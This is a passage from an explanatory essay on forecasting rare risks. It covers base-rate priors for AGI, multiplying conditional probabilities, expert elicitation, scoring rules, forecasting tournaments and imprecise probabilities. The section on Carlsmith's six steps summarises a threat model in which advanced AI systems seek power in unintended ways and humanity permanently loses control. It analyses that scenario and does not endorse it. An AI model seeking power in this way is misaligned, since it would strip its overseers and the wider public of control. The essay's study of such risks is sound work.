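(The formula also assumes a certain firmness of belief. Davidson's general version is 1/(1/f + n/v), where a smaller v makes failures count for more. He thought values of v between 0.5 and 1 reasonable. With 0.5, the 4.2% becomes 3.6%.)

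The answer depends mostly on f. Davidson drew on four reference classes, which have these consequences:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/50 (optimistic), 1/300 (conservative), at least 1/3,000 | 12%, 4.2%, at least 0.5% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% |
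| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 8.9% |

He considered ambitious technologies the most relevant class. He listed 11 successful efforts, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out projects that failed, he also gave a conservative figure, which implies a 25% chance of success within a century. The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. The technologies under development in 2020 provide a check on the method. If the same reasoning, applied to every ambitious field, predicted several revolutions per decade, the starting chance would be too high.

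Davidson used his judgment to combine the classes into a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives 1.5% to 8.9% by 2036. He called all his arguments from reference classes fairly weak. His figures for ambitious technologies alone differ by a factor of 60, far more than the figures for different classes do. So two people can agree on the reference class and still disagree about what it implies.

The start date matters less. With f at 1/300, starting in 2000 gives 4.8% and starting in 1650 gives 2.3%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, gives 0.2% if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year in the twentieth century. Davidson instead weighted the years by the pace of technological progress and got about 3%. The length of a trial hardly matters if f changes with it. With months in place of years, f is about 1/3,600, and the answer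 is 192/(3,600 + 768 + 191), which is still 4.2%.

### Six more failures

If 2026 also ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures. The chance for the next year will be 1/370 instead of 1/364, and the chance for the next 16 years will be 16/385, which again rounds to 4.2%. (For 2036 itself the figure drops to 2.6%, because only ten years will be left.)

During those six years, AI systems went from completing passages of text to writing working software and proving new theorems. The result would have been the same if they had not improved at all, because it depends only on the number of years without AGI. Davidson acknowledged this in 2021, and thought the evidence it leaves out would lower the chance of AGI in the next few years, since the best systems were nowhere near it. Much of the evidence since then would raise that chance.

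The 4.2% is therefore a prior in the strict sense. It may be a reasonable starting point for the person in isolation, but anyone who has followed the field should update it on what they have seen. The number is low mostly because the starting estimate was 1/300 per year, which 64 failures only reduced to 1/364. Someone who gives AGI a very low probability by this method must have started out expecting it to take centuries.

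Calendar years may also be a poor measure of effort, since many more people work on AI now than in 1956. In another version, Davidson counted each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far as one trial. He assumed 1/300 per year for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. A year of such growth contains about 4.2 trials, so f is about 1/1,270. He estimated that AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, or 10.5 trials a year. The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 then contain about 670 failures, and the next 16 years contain about 170 more trials, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 170/(1,270 + 670 + 170), or 8%.

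He also tried counting each 1% increase in the most computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. To do this, he had to guess how much computation matters compared with research. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44, or more than five halvings, while the total years of research had roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation. With f still based on 1/300 per year, the chance by 2036 was 7% if the most expensive training run by then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

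Davidson gave the three units equal weight, set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and lowered the weight of any version on which AGI had been likely to arrive before 2020. He estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

These results date from 2021, and one of the inputs was soon out of date. The largest training run at the time, for OpenAI's GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million, and Davidson called $100 million by 2036 a conservative assumption. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Higher spending makes the $100 billion case look more realistic, but under this method it also adds failed trials. GPT-4 was not AGI, so each 1% increase in the computation used to train it counts as another failure and lowers the estimated chance of success on the next trial. The method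 does this even though GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3, because counting computation instead of years still doesn't account for progress in capability.

Davidson also estimated the chance of AGI if it required several separate achievements. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25%. The chance by 2036 then rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, because success in the earliest years became very unlikely and more of the 25% fell in later years. He assumed only that at least one achievement was still missing in 2020. Someone willing to say which ones are missing can estimate the chance of each one separately.

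### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Suppose an accident at the plant requires the pump to fail, the alarm to stay silent and the operator to notice nothing. The chance that all three happen is

P(pump) × P(alarm | pump) × P(operator | pump and alarm)

where each factor after the first is the probability of a step *given* that the earlier ones have happened. The maintenance records might show that the pump fails in 10% of deployments, that the alarm fails in 20% and that operators miss 30% of the faults in drills. Multiplying these gives 0.6%, well below the break-even probability of 2%.

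But a power cut can stop the pump and the alarm together. If the alarm is silent in 60% of the cases where the pump has failed, and an operator without an alarm or lights misses the fault half the time, the product is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 3%. The officials should then require the safeguard. The maintenance records accurately showed how often the alarm fails on an ordinary day, but the officials needed to know how often it fails when the pump has failed.

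The forecaster Nate Silver made a similar mistake in 2015, when he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, for a total chance of 1/64, or about 2%. Trump won, and Silver later accepted that his estimate had been far too low. According to titotal, Silver's most likely error was overlooking the correlation between the stages. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown himself to be stronger than he looked, so his chances of surviving the later ones should go up. If Silver had given Trump a 50% chance at the first stage and 80% at each of the others, his estimate would have been about 16%.

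### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this method to estimate the chance that by 2070 people will lose control of advanced AI and this will cause an *existential catastrophe*, roughly one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make plans, and they represent the world well enough to work out what power over people would allow them to do.

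| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
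| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication is correct. The probabilities themselves are judgments, and Carlsmith describes them as unstable.

The 40% in step 5 is conditional on the first four steps having already happened. A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far from the end of human control, but in that world companies and governments have used dangerous systems despite strong reasons not to, and probably after several warnings. Carlsmith thinks that such a world might still recover but is already in serious trouble. If someone forgot the condition and entered today's chance of humanity losing power, which is 5.4% on his figures, the final product would fall to 0.7%, because the calculation would count the doubts about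 steps 1 to 4 twice.

Small changes at each step produce a large change in the product. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values he found plausible, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. If the errors at different steps are independent, some will cancel. Six errors that each multiply or divide a probability by 1.25 at random will typically change the product by a factor of about 1.7. But one person usually makes all six estimates, and someone too hopeful about one step is likely to be too hopeful about the others. If all six errors go in the same direction, they change the product by a factor of 3.8.

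In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Even if steps 1 and 2 were certain, the product would be only 9.9%, so an estimate above 10% requires a higher probability for at least one later step or an allowance for catastrophes that don't require all six steps.

Carlsmith regards his product as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without one of his steps. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without the strong incentives of step 2, or a system less advanced than the ones he describes might seek power. He would have added one or two percentage points for these cases. The officials' 3% is also a lower bound, since it covers only accidents that begin with the pump. To estimate the total risk, they would have to add the probability of accidents that begin in other ways.

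The base-rate method can supply a figure for step 1. With f at 1/300, Davidson's rule gives a 12% chance that AGI arrives between 2021 and 2070. Replacing Carlsmith's 65% with 12% would lower his final figure to about 1%. The two estimates are of slightly different things, because Carlsmith's systems need not match humans at every task. Carlsmith also drew on expert opinion and the course of AI progress, which Davidson deliberately left out.

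### Does a long list of steps bias the answer?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned of a "multiple stage fallacy", in which someone makes an event look improbable by dividing it into many stages. Suppose someone gives nearly certain steps only 90% because they are reluctant to go higher. Six such steps multiply to 53%, and twelve to 28%, so the answer depends largely on how many steps the person chooses to list. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so their conditional probabilities stay too close to their unconditional ones, as Silver's probably did.

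The bias can also raise an estimate of risk. Someone could list six things that must go right for humanity to keep control of AI and give each an 80% chance. The product is 26%, which leaves a 74% chance of losing control. Both lists can reasonably describe the same future, so someone with consistent probabilities would get the same answer from either. If the answers differ, at least one list contains a mistake, though the difference doesn't show which.

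Carlsmith replies that some events really do require many things to happen, and that a short list can hide them. "The accident happens" is a single step, but it requires a broken pump, a silent alarm and an inattentive operator. He also repeated his estimate with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to his original 5.1%. He admits this is only weak support, because he was already used to the six-step version and was trying to make his numbers agree. Three-step estimates from people who had never seen the six-step version would be a better test.

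The objection is a good reason to distrust a product of hurried guesses, but it doesn't show that a single guess about the whole event would be better. A sensible precaution is to write down an overall estimate before listing any steps. If the product is a tenth of that estimate, the forecaster should ask of each step whether they would still be so doubtful if everything before it had already happened. Sometimes the answer will be yes, and the first estimate was too high.

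Listing the steps also shows which ones have any data behind them. For an asteroid disaster, astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but, as titotal points out, nobody has a record of how often people manage to deflect one. In Carlsmith's list, step 1 has at least the rough precedents Davidson collected. Steps 3 to 5 have nothing comparable, a difficulty Narayanan and Kapoor describe in *AI as Normal Technology*, so the probabilities for those steps have to come from somebody's judgment.

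## Asking people for probabilities and combining their answers

Suppose the authority asks three engineers for the chance of an accident in the next deployment, and they answer 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The officials then have to judge how far to trust each engineer and combine the three numbers into one. With a break-even probability of 2%, the way they combine the answers can determine whether they grant the licence.

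### Putting the question

*Structured elicitation* is a fixed procedure for getting probabilities from people. The first step is to define the event precisely enough that two people who knew everything that happened would agree on whether it occurred. If one engineer counts a small coolant leak as an accident and another doesn't, they will give different numbers even if they agree about the plant.

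Next, the interviewer asks for a range before a best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it and give ranges that are too narrow. Suppose the quantity is the number of accidents in the next 1,000 deployments. An engineer first gives a low figure that she thinks has a 5% chance of being above the true number, then a high figure that she thinks has a 5% chance of being below it. She then gives a middle figure, which she thinks the true number is equally likely to be above or below. Statisticians call these three figures *quantiles*. The engineer then writes down her reasons, reads the other engineers' figures and reasons, and revises her own answer in private.

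When the chance is small, the form in which people are asked to give it can greatly change their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, FRI gave people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The examples may have lowered the second answers, and the percentage scale may have raised the first ones. Either way, most of these people can't have had a settled number in mind. Engineers who work with accident rates would probably change their answers much less, but asking them in both forms and querying any answers that don't match takes little effort.

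### Agreement or test scores

Two well-known procedures differ in what happens after the experts have given their ranges. In the *Sheffield method*, which Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield, a facilitator shows everyone's ranges to the group, and the experts explain them to one another. They then agree on a single distribution to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them. This is easier to settle than whose opinion is right, and the result need not match what any of the experts believes.

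Discussion helps most when the experts know different things. If the third engineer said 10% because she has seen corrosion in the valves, she can tell the other two, and they can take it into account. No formula applied to the three numbers alone could include that information. But the group may follow its most senior or most talkative member, so a lot depends on how well the facilitator prevents this.

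Roger Cooke's *classical model* weights experts by how well they do on test questions, without requiring them to agree. Each expert also gives ranges for ten or so questions from the same field, to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts don't. If an expert's 90% ranges are sound, about one answer in ten should fall outside them, and five or more in ten would do so only about once in 600 times. Cooke turns a probability of this kind into a score for accuracy, though his version also checks how the answers fall on either side of the expert's middle values. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a score for how narrow the ranges are. An expert whose accuracy is too low gets no weight.

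Abigail Colson and Cooke tested these weights in 2017 on 33 studies. The weighted combination beat a simple average in 32 of them when tested on the same questions used to set the weights. When they set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, it still won in 26 of 33. The simple average was better calibrated, but the weighted combination won because its ranges were narrower and much more informative. Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage in 14 earlier studies. The evidence therefore moderately favours performance weighting for subjects in which someone can write good test questions. The Sheffield method has no comparable record, because it doesn't require questions with known answers.

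For the licensing decision, the analyst could test engineers on the failure rates of pumps and valves at other plants. Their scores can't show whether an engineer who does well on pumps is also good at judging a new design.

### How accurate forecasters are

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events she gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make her useful. If she gives every plant the industry's average accident rate, she is calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish dangerous plants from safe ones.

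Most of the evidence on forecasters comes from tournaments that an American intelligence research agency held between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won, and it called its top 2% of forecasters each year *superforecasters*. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues attribute improvements in accuracy to training in probability, working in teams, and putting the best forecasters together.

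The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower is better. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) used it to test whether precise numbers hold more information than words. They illustrate how words can mislead with the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. America's military chiefs privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to be favourable.

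Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 of the project's forecasts to the middle of the band each fell in. They did this separately with seven bands, which correspond to the phrases that intelligence analysts use, such as "very unlikely"; with three, for low, medium and high confidence; and with two, for saying only whether something is likely. The table gives the median increase in the Brier score from each rounding.

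| Forecasters | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| All forecasters | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 55% | 142% |

The superforecasters' numbers evidently contain information that would be lost in words. But the loss looks larger than it is when expressed as a percentage, because their scores were already so low. A forecast of 1% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. If the forecast is rounded to 7%, the middle of the lowest band, it scores about 0.005, which is about fifty times worse but still very good.

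That lowest band, from 0 to 14%, is the one that matters to the licensing authority. Rounding the superforecasters' answers within it worsened their median score by 32%. For the forecasters as a whole, rounding improved the median score by 0.5%, and a second scoring method showed a larger improvement. The whole group's small probabilities were typically too extreme, so an ordinary forecaster's distinction between 1% and 3% may be worth nothing. The forecasts looked ahead only 76 days on average, and Friedman and colleagues make no claim about forecasts over several years.

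### Scoring small probabilities

A *proper scoring rule* is one under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what she really believes. Suppose she believes the chance is q and reports p. Her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. If the rule used the distance instead of its square, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do better to exaggerate.

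The *logarithmic score* is also proper. Its penalty is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If an accident occurs, an engineer who said 1% gets a penalty of 4.6, one who said one in a million gets 13.8, and one who said zero gets an infinite penalty. Their Brier scores hardly differ, at 0.98 for the first engineer and 1.00 for the other two. If no accident occurs, all three get very small penalties under both rules.

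This makes it hard to catch people who overstate small risks. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters answer different sets of questions. By Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score. Under the Brier score it would take about a trillion. (Working directly from their assumptions gives nearer two billion for the logarithmic score, which only helps their case.)

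Their conclusion that nobody could detect the fault by experience is too strong. The numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on the ordinary ones outweighs the small difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, that luck would cancel, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. The two would give different answers on only about a thousand of them. When the true chances are tiny, an examiner could need even fewer forecasts by collecting only events to which someone had given 1%. If none of 300 such events happens, the 1% was probably too high, since there would be only about a 5% chance of that if it were right.

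An examiner could find 300 comparable cases for failures of industrial equipment. Nobody can do that for human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds there. Even for equipment, distinguishing a probability of one in 10,000 from one in a million would take about 30,000 cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score's infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens gives unsure forecasters a reason to report the top of their range. But an honest forecaster would often report a number near the top anyway. If she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, her probability is the average, about 0.5%, and reporting that number gives her the best expected score. The incentive does harm only if she reports a higher number out of caution.

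Statisticians have begun to work on the problem for quantities that are sometimes extreme, such as rainfall. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) splits a forecast into the chance that the quantity passes a high threshold and how far it goes over if it does, so that an examiner can check the second part separately. This check still needs recorded cases in which the quantity passed the threshold.

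Replying to criticism from the risk analyst Nassim Taleb, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) say they designed the superforecasting programme for intelligence analysts. It used questions that resolve quickly and aimed to catch most events with few false alarms. Taleb wants warnings of disasters that could bring down a whole system, even if that means many false alarms. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers say superforecasting was never meant for such cases.

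### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the same year, Tetlock helped FRI run a tournament on these rare disasters. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, gave probabilities for catastrophes from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. They worked first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally saw another team's arguments. FRI paid prizes for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

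The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award the prizes, so they used *reciprocal scoring* for the long-range questions. Each forecaster also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and was scored on the accuracy of those predictions. The hope is that the best way to predict other careful people is to think hard about the question itself. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this for AI risk, because more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth when there is so little evidence. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that superforecasters predicted others' answers better than experts did, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small group who often talk to one another, so the result may reflect familiarity with each other's views rather than insight into the questions.

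These were the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction, which the organisers defined as leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Middle half of the answers for 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | Near 0 to 1% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.25% to 12% |

The median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among experts. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% and 6%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups also differed in background. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in these risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

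Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesians weighing the evidence. They suspect that people looked for support for what they already thought, since they would never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. The experts most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

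The bias is plausible, but stubbornness isn't the only explanation. Perfect Bayesians who start with different priors can also stay far apart when the evidence is weak, as the two officials did after thirty deployments. Some participants have also said they were tired by the time the two groups met.

A smaller study gave people from the two extremes a better chance to persuade each other by bringing them together to find out where they disagreed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. They then looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow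 the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and FRI scored them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI. The figures below are the probabilities they had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
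|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four outcomes all resulted from one general advance in language models. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by between 2 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, but on climate technology the experts were less accurate. The experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million.

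Individual forecasters from both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so this result is less damning than it seems. Still, an official who has a good trend line needs some reason to think an expert would do better before paying for one.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long run. The correlations were all close to zero, so short-range accuracy is almost no basis for choosing between 0.38% and 3%.

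AI has progressed faster than the superforecasters expected, which might lead them to raise their figure, and a survey taken after the tournament suggests by how much. The superforecasters who answered it had given a median forecast of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100 during the tournament. When the survey asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, their median was 1%. The experts who answered went from 2% to 6%. So even if the superforecasters were certain that the technology would arrive by then, their forecast would be well below the experts'. The two groups disagree mostly about what such systems would do, which the settled questions didn't test.

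### AI systems as forecasters

FRI's ForecastBench compares language models with human forecasters on questions about events that have not yet happened, so the models can't have read the answers during training. In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best language model had 0.101. Based on the trend at that time, FRI expected the models to catch up around the end of 2026.

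Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). It objects that the human scores date from 2024, so people and newer models have not answered all the same questions. Developers now know what kind of questions to expect and where the answers come from. The superforecasters also had to answer many questions quickly and without their teams. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but these are real weaknesses, and all of them favor the models. They matter less to an authority that was never going to hire superforecasters, because it would want to know how the model compares with its own busy staff.

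Small probabilities are difficult for language models too. Danny Halawi and colleagues, who built a forecasting system from language models in 2024, found that it hedged on questions where human forecasters were almost certain. Developers have some reason to encourage hedging. *AlphaBet* (2026), a project that trains language models to predict events, includes instructions never to answer 0 or 1 unless the outcome is impossible or certain, because confident errors receive the largest penalty under the scoring rule. The instruction is sound, but a model that applied it too broadly would behave like Narayanan and Kapoor's forecaster who never goes below 1%.

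But it would be much easier to catch. A person might answer a few hundred questions a year, while a model can answer 30,000 about rare equipment failures in an afternoon, so the authority could test a model's small probabilities in a way it could never test an engineer's. The test would apply only to events with a record, and the developer might replace the model before the results came in.

### Combining the answers

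The three engineers said 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Their average is 3.7%, and at that probability the authority should require the safeguard. The authority could instead take the geometric mean of the *odds*, which are the probability of an accident divided by the probability of no accident. The engineers' odds are 1/999, 1/99 and 1/9. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is about 1/96. This corresponds to a probability of 1.0%, at which the authority should leave the safeguard out.

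The rules react differently when one engineer changes his or her mind:

| Rule | 0.1%, 1%, 10% | Lowest becomes one in a million | Highest becomes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.7% | 3.7% | 10.4% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The most worried engineer largely determines the average. An engineer who gives a very low probability can lower the geometric mean tenfold, and one who says zero makes it zero whatever the others think. Neither extreme has much effect on the median, which is why many surveys report it. But the median can hide how worried many respondents are. The tournament's AI experts gave extinction a median chance of 3%, but a quarter of them put it at 12% or more, and the quartiles alone imply that their average was at least about 3.8%.

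The average is right when exactly one of the answers is correct and nobody knows which. Suppose the maker fits one of three valves at random, and the accident rates with them are 0.1%, 1% and 10%. A thousand deployments would then have about 37 accidents, but an authority using the geometric mean, 1%, would plan for only ten. If a pump accident and a valve accident can't happen together, their average probabilities also add up to the average probability of "pump or valve". This generally fails for the geometric mean.

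The geometric mean of odds has the advantage of giving the same result whether people combine their probabilities before or after updating on new evidence. It seems odd for a group's opinion to depend on that order. The two officials began at 50% and 80% for "flawed". Averaging these gives 65%, which the thirty clean deployments lower to 29%. If the officials update first and average afterwards, they get 33%. The geometric mean of odds gives 31% in either order, because the evidence multiplies both officials' odds by the same factor.

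Neither rule is enough if the engineers have separate evidence. Suppose three people each start at 50%, and each independently finds something that raises their probability to 70%. Someone who knew all three findings would multiply the odds by 7/3 three times and reach 93%, but both rules give 70%. The Good Judgment Project therefore pushed its combined forecasts further from 50%, after giving more weight to people with better records, and won its tournament with this method. Pushing a small probability of disaster further from 50% makes it even smaller, which would be a mistake if the engineers had all based their estimates on the same manual.

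Combining answers helps because individual errors partly cancel. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast on the settled questions was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. Errors that everybody shares, like those in the forecasts of AI progress, don't cancel.

A dispute over *Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous Froolow, shows how much can depend on the rule for combining probabilities. Froolow collected many people's probabilities for the steps in an argument like Carlsmith's. He drew one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers to get a risk of catastrophe, and repeated this many times. The results varied widely, with about a third below 1% and 7.6% above 35%. Froolow summarised them by the geometric mean of their odds, which gave a risk of 1.6%, whereas their ordinary average was 9.65%.

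A critic replied that anyone placing a bet needs the average. Froolow had described the spread as covering different worlds we might be living in, each with its own level of risk, which matches the case of the three valves. The critic accepted the geometric mean for combining opinions, but not for working out one's own probability from several possible worlds. That seems right, and it makes 9.65% the better summary of the essay's model. Multiplying the probabilities of several steps also widens the gap between the average and the geometric mean. If two independent steps each had estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, multiplying the averages would give 0.14%, and multiplying the geometric means would give 0.011%, about a thirteenth as much.

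Froolow replied that he cared more about the spread than about either summary, because a risk that is either negligible or very large may call for different measures from one that is moderate in every case. The critic thought this depended on what the measures could change. A 10% risk can be an even chance of a 1% or a 19% risk, or a one in ten chance of near-certain disaster. The two are equivalent for a single decision about whether to fit the safeguard, but they differ if the authority can first find out which case it is in, for example by inspecting the valve.

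## Using a range of probabilities when one number would be arbitrary

The authority could keep all three of the engineers' probabilities, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, instead of combining them into one number. A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that someone uses in place of a single one. An event's *lower probability* is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and its *upper probability* is the highest. For an accident, these would be 0.1% and 10%. Philosophers and statisticians call this approach imprecise probabilities.

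When evidence arrives, the authority updates each prior in the set separately by Bayes' rule. Suppose the set contains every prior for "flawed" from one official's 50% to the other's 80%. After the thirty clean deployments, the chance of an accident in the next one ranges from 1.0% to 2.4%, so using the safeguard is the better choice under some of these priors but not others.

The two end points of a range leave out some of what the set of probabilities contains. Suppose the range for an accident is 1% to 3% at an old plant and 2% to 4% at a new one. If every member of the set makes an accident one percentage point more likely at the new plant, then the new plant is more dangerous according to every member, even though the ranges overlap. *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) sets out the usual reading, on which someone is definitely more confident of one claim than of another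 only if every member of her set assigns the first a higher probability.

### Building a range from the record

In 1996 the statistician Peter Walley proposed a way to build a credal set from counts of past outcomes. With only two outcomes, such as "accident" and "no accident", it is the *imprecise beta model*. Each prior in the set is worth *s* imaginary deployments, of which a fraction *t* ended in accidents. After *k* accidents in *n* real deployments, that prior's estimate is (k + st)/(n + s). Walley fixed *s* and let *t* take every value between 0 and 1, so the estimates run from

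k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s)

Before any deployments the range is 0 to 100%, whatever *s* is. It then narrows as the clean record grows:

| Clean deployments | Range with s = 1 | Range with s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| 1 | 0 to 50% | 0 to 67% |
| 30 | 0 to 3.2% | 0 to 6.25% |
| 60 | 0 to 1.6% | 0 to 3.2% |
| 300 | 0 to 0.33% | 0 to 0.66% |

After thirty deployments without an accident, both ranges include the break-even probability. If the thirty-first deployment had ended in an accident, the range with *s* = 2 would be 3.0% to 9.1%. That is entirely above the break-even probability, so the authority could require the safeguard without choosing a number inside the range.

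The uniform and Jeffreys priors led to opposite decisions, and their estimates, 3.1% and 1.6%, are the midpoints of the two ranges in the thirty-deployment row. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) notes that estimates based on equal splits depend on how people group the outcomes. Reporting the whole range avoids this problem. If someone divides "no accident" into three kinds of uneventful deployment and shares two imaginary deployments equally among the four outcomes, the single estimate drops from 3.1% to 1.6%, but the range is still 0 to 6.25%.

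But someone still has to choose *s*. According to *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022), Walley suggested a value of no more than 2. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) describes a common approach, which is to require that the first observation halve the width of the range. In the beta model, that makes *s* equal to 1. The paper describes this choice as subjective, and it can matter. For any clean record of 50 to 97 deployments, the range lies wholly below 2% with *s* = 1 but extends above 2% with *s* = 2.

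Walley's small values of *s* are meant for people with no prior information and work badly for people who have some, as *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) found when it applied the model to equipment failures. Suppose the officials are sure from experience that the accident rate is between 1% and 5%, so they restrict *t* to that range and keep *s* at 2. Thirty deployments without an accident then lower the range to between 0.06% and 0.3%. That drop is far too large, since a system with a 5% accident rate would get through thirty deployments without an accident about one time in five. The paper concludes that setting *s* to 2 makes the estimates change too quickly when the count is zero, and lets *s* vary over a range as well. If *s* could be anywhere from 2 to 100, the officials would get a wide but believable range of 0.06%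 to 3.8%.

### Why one number might be wrong

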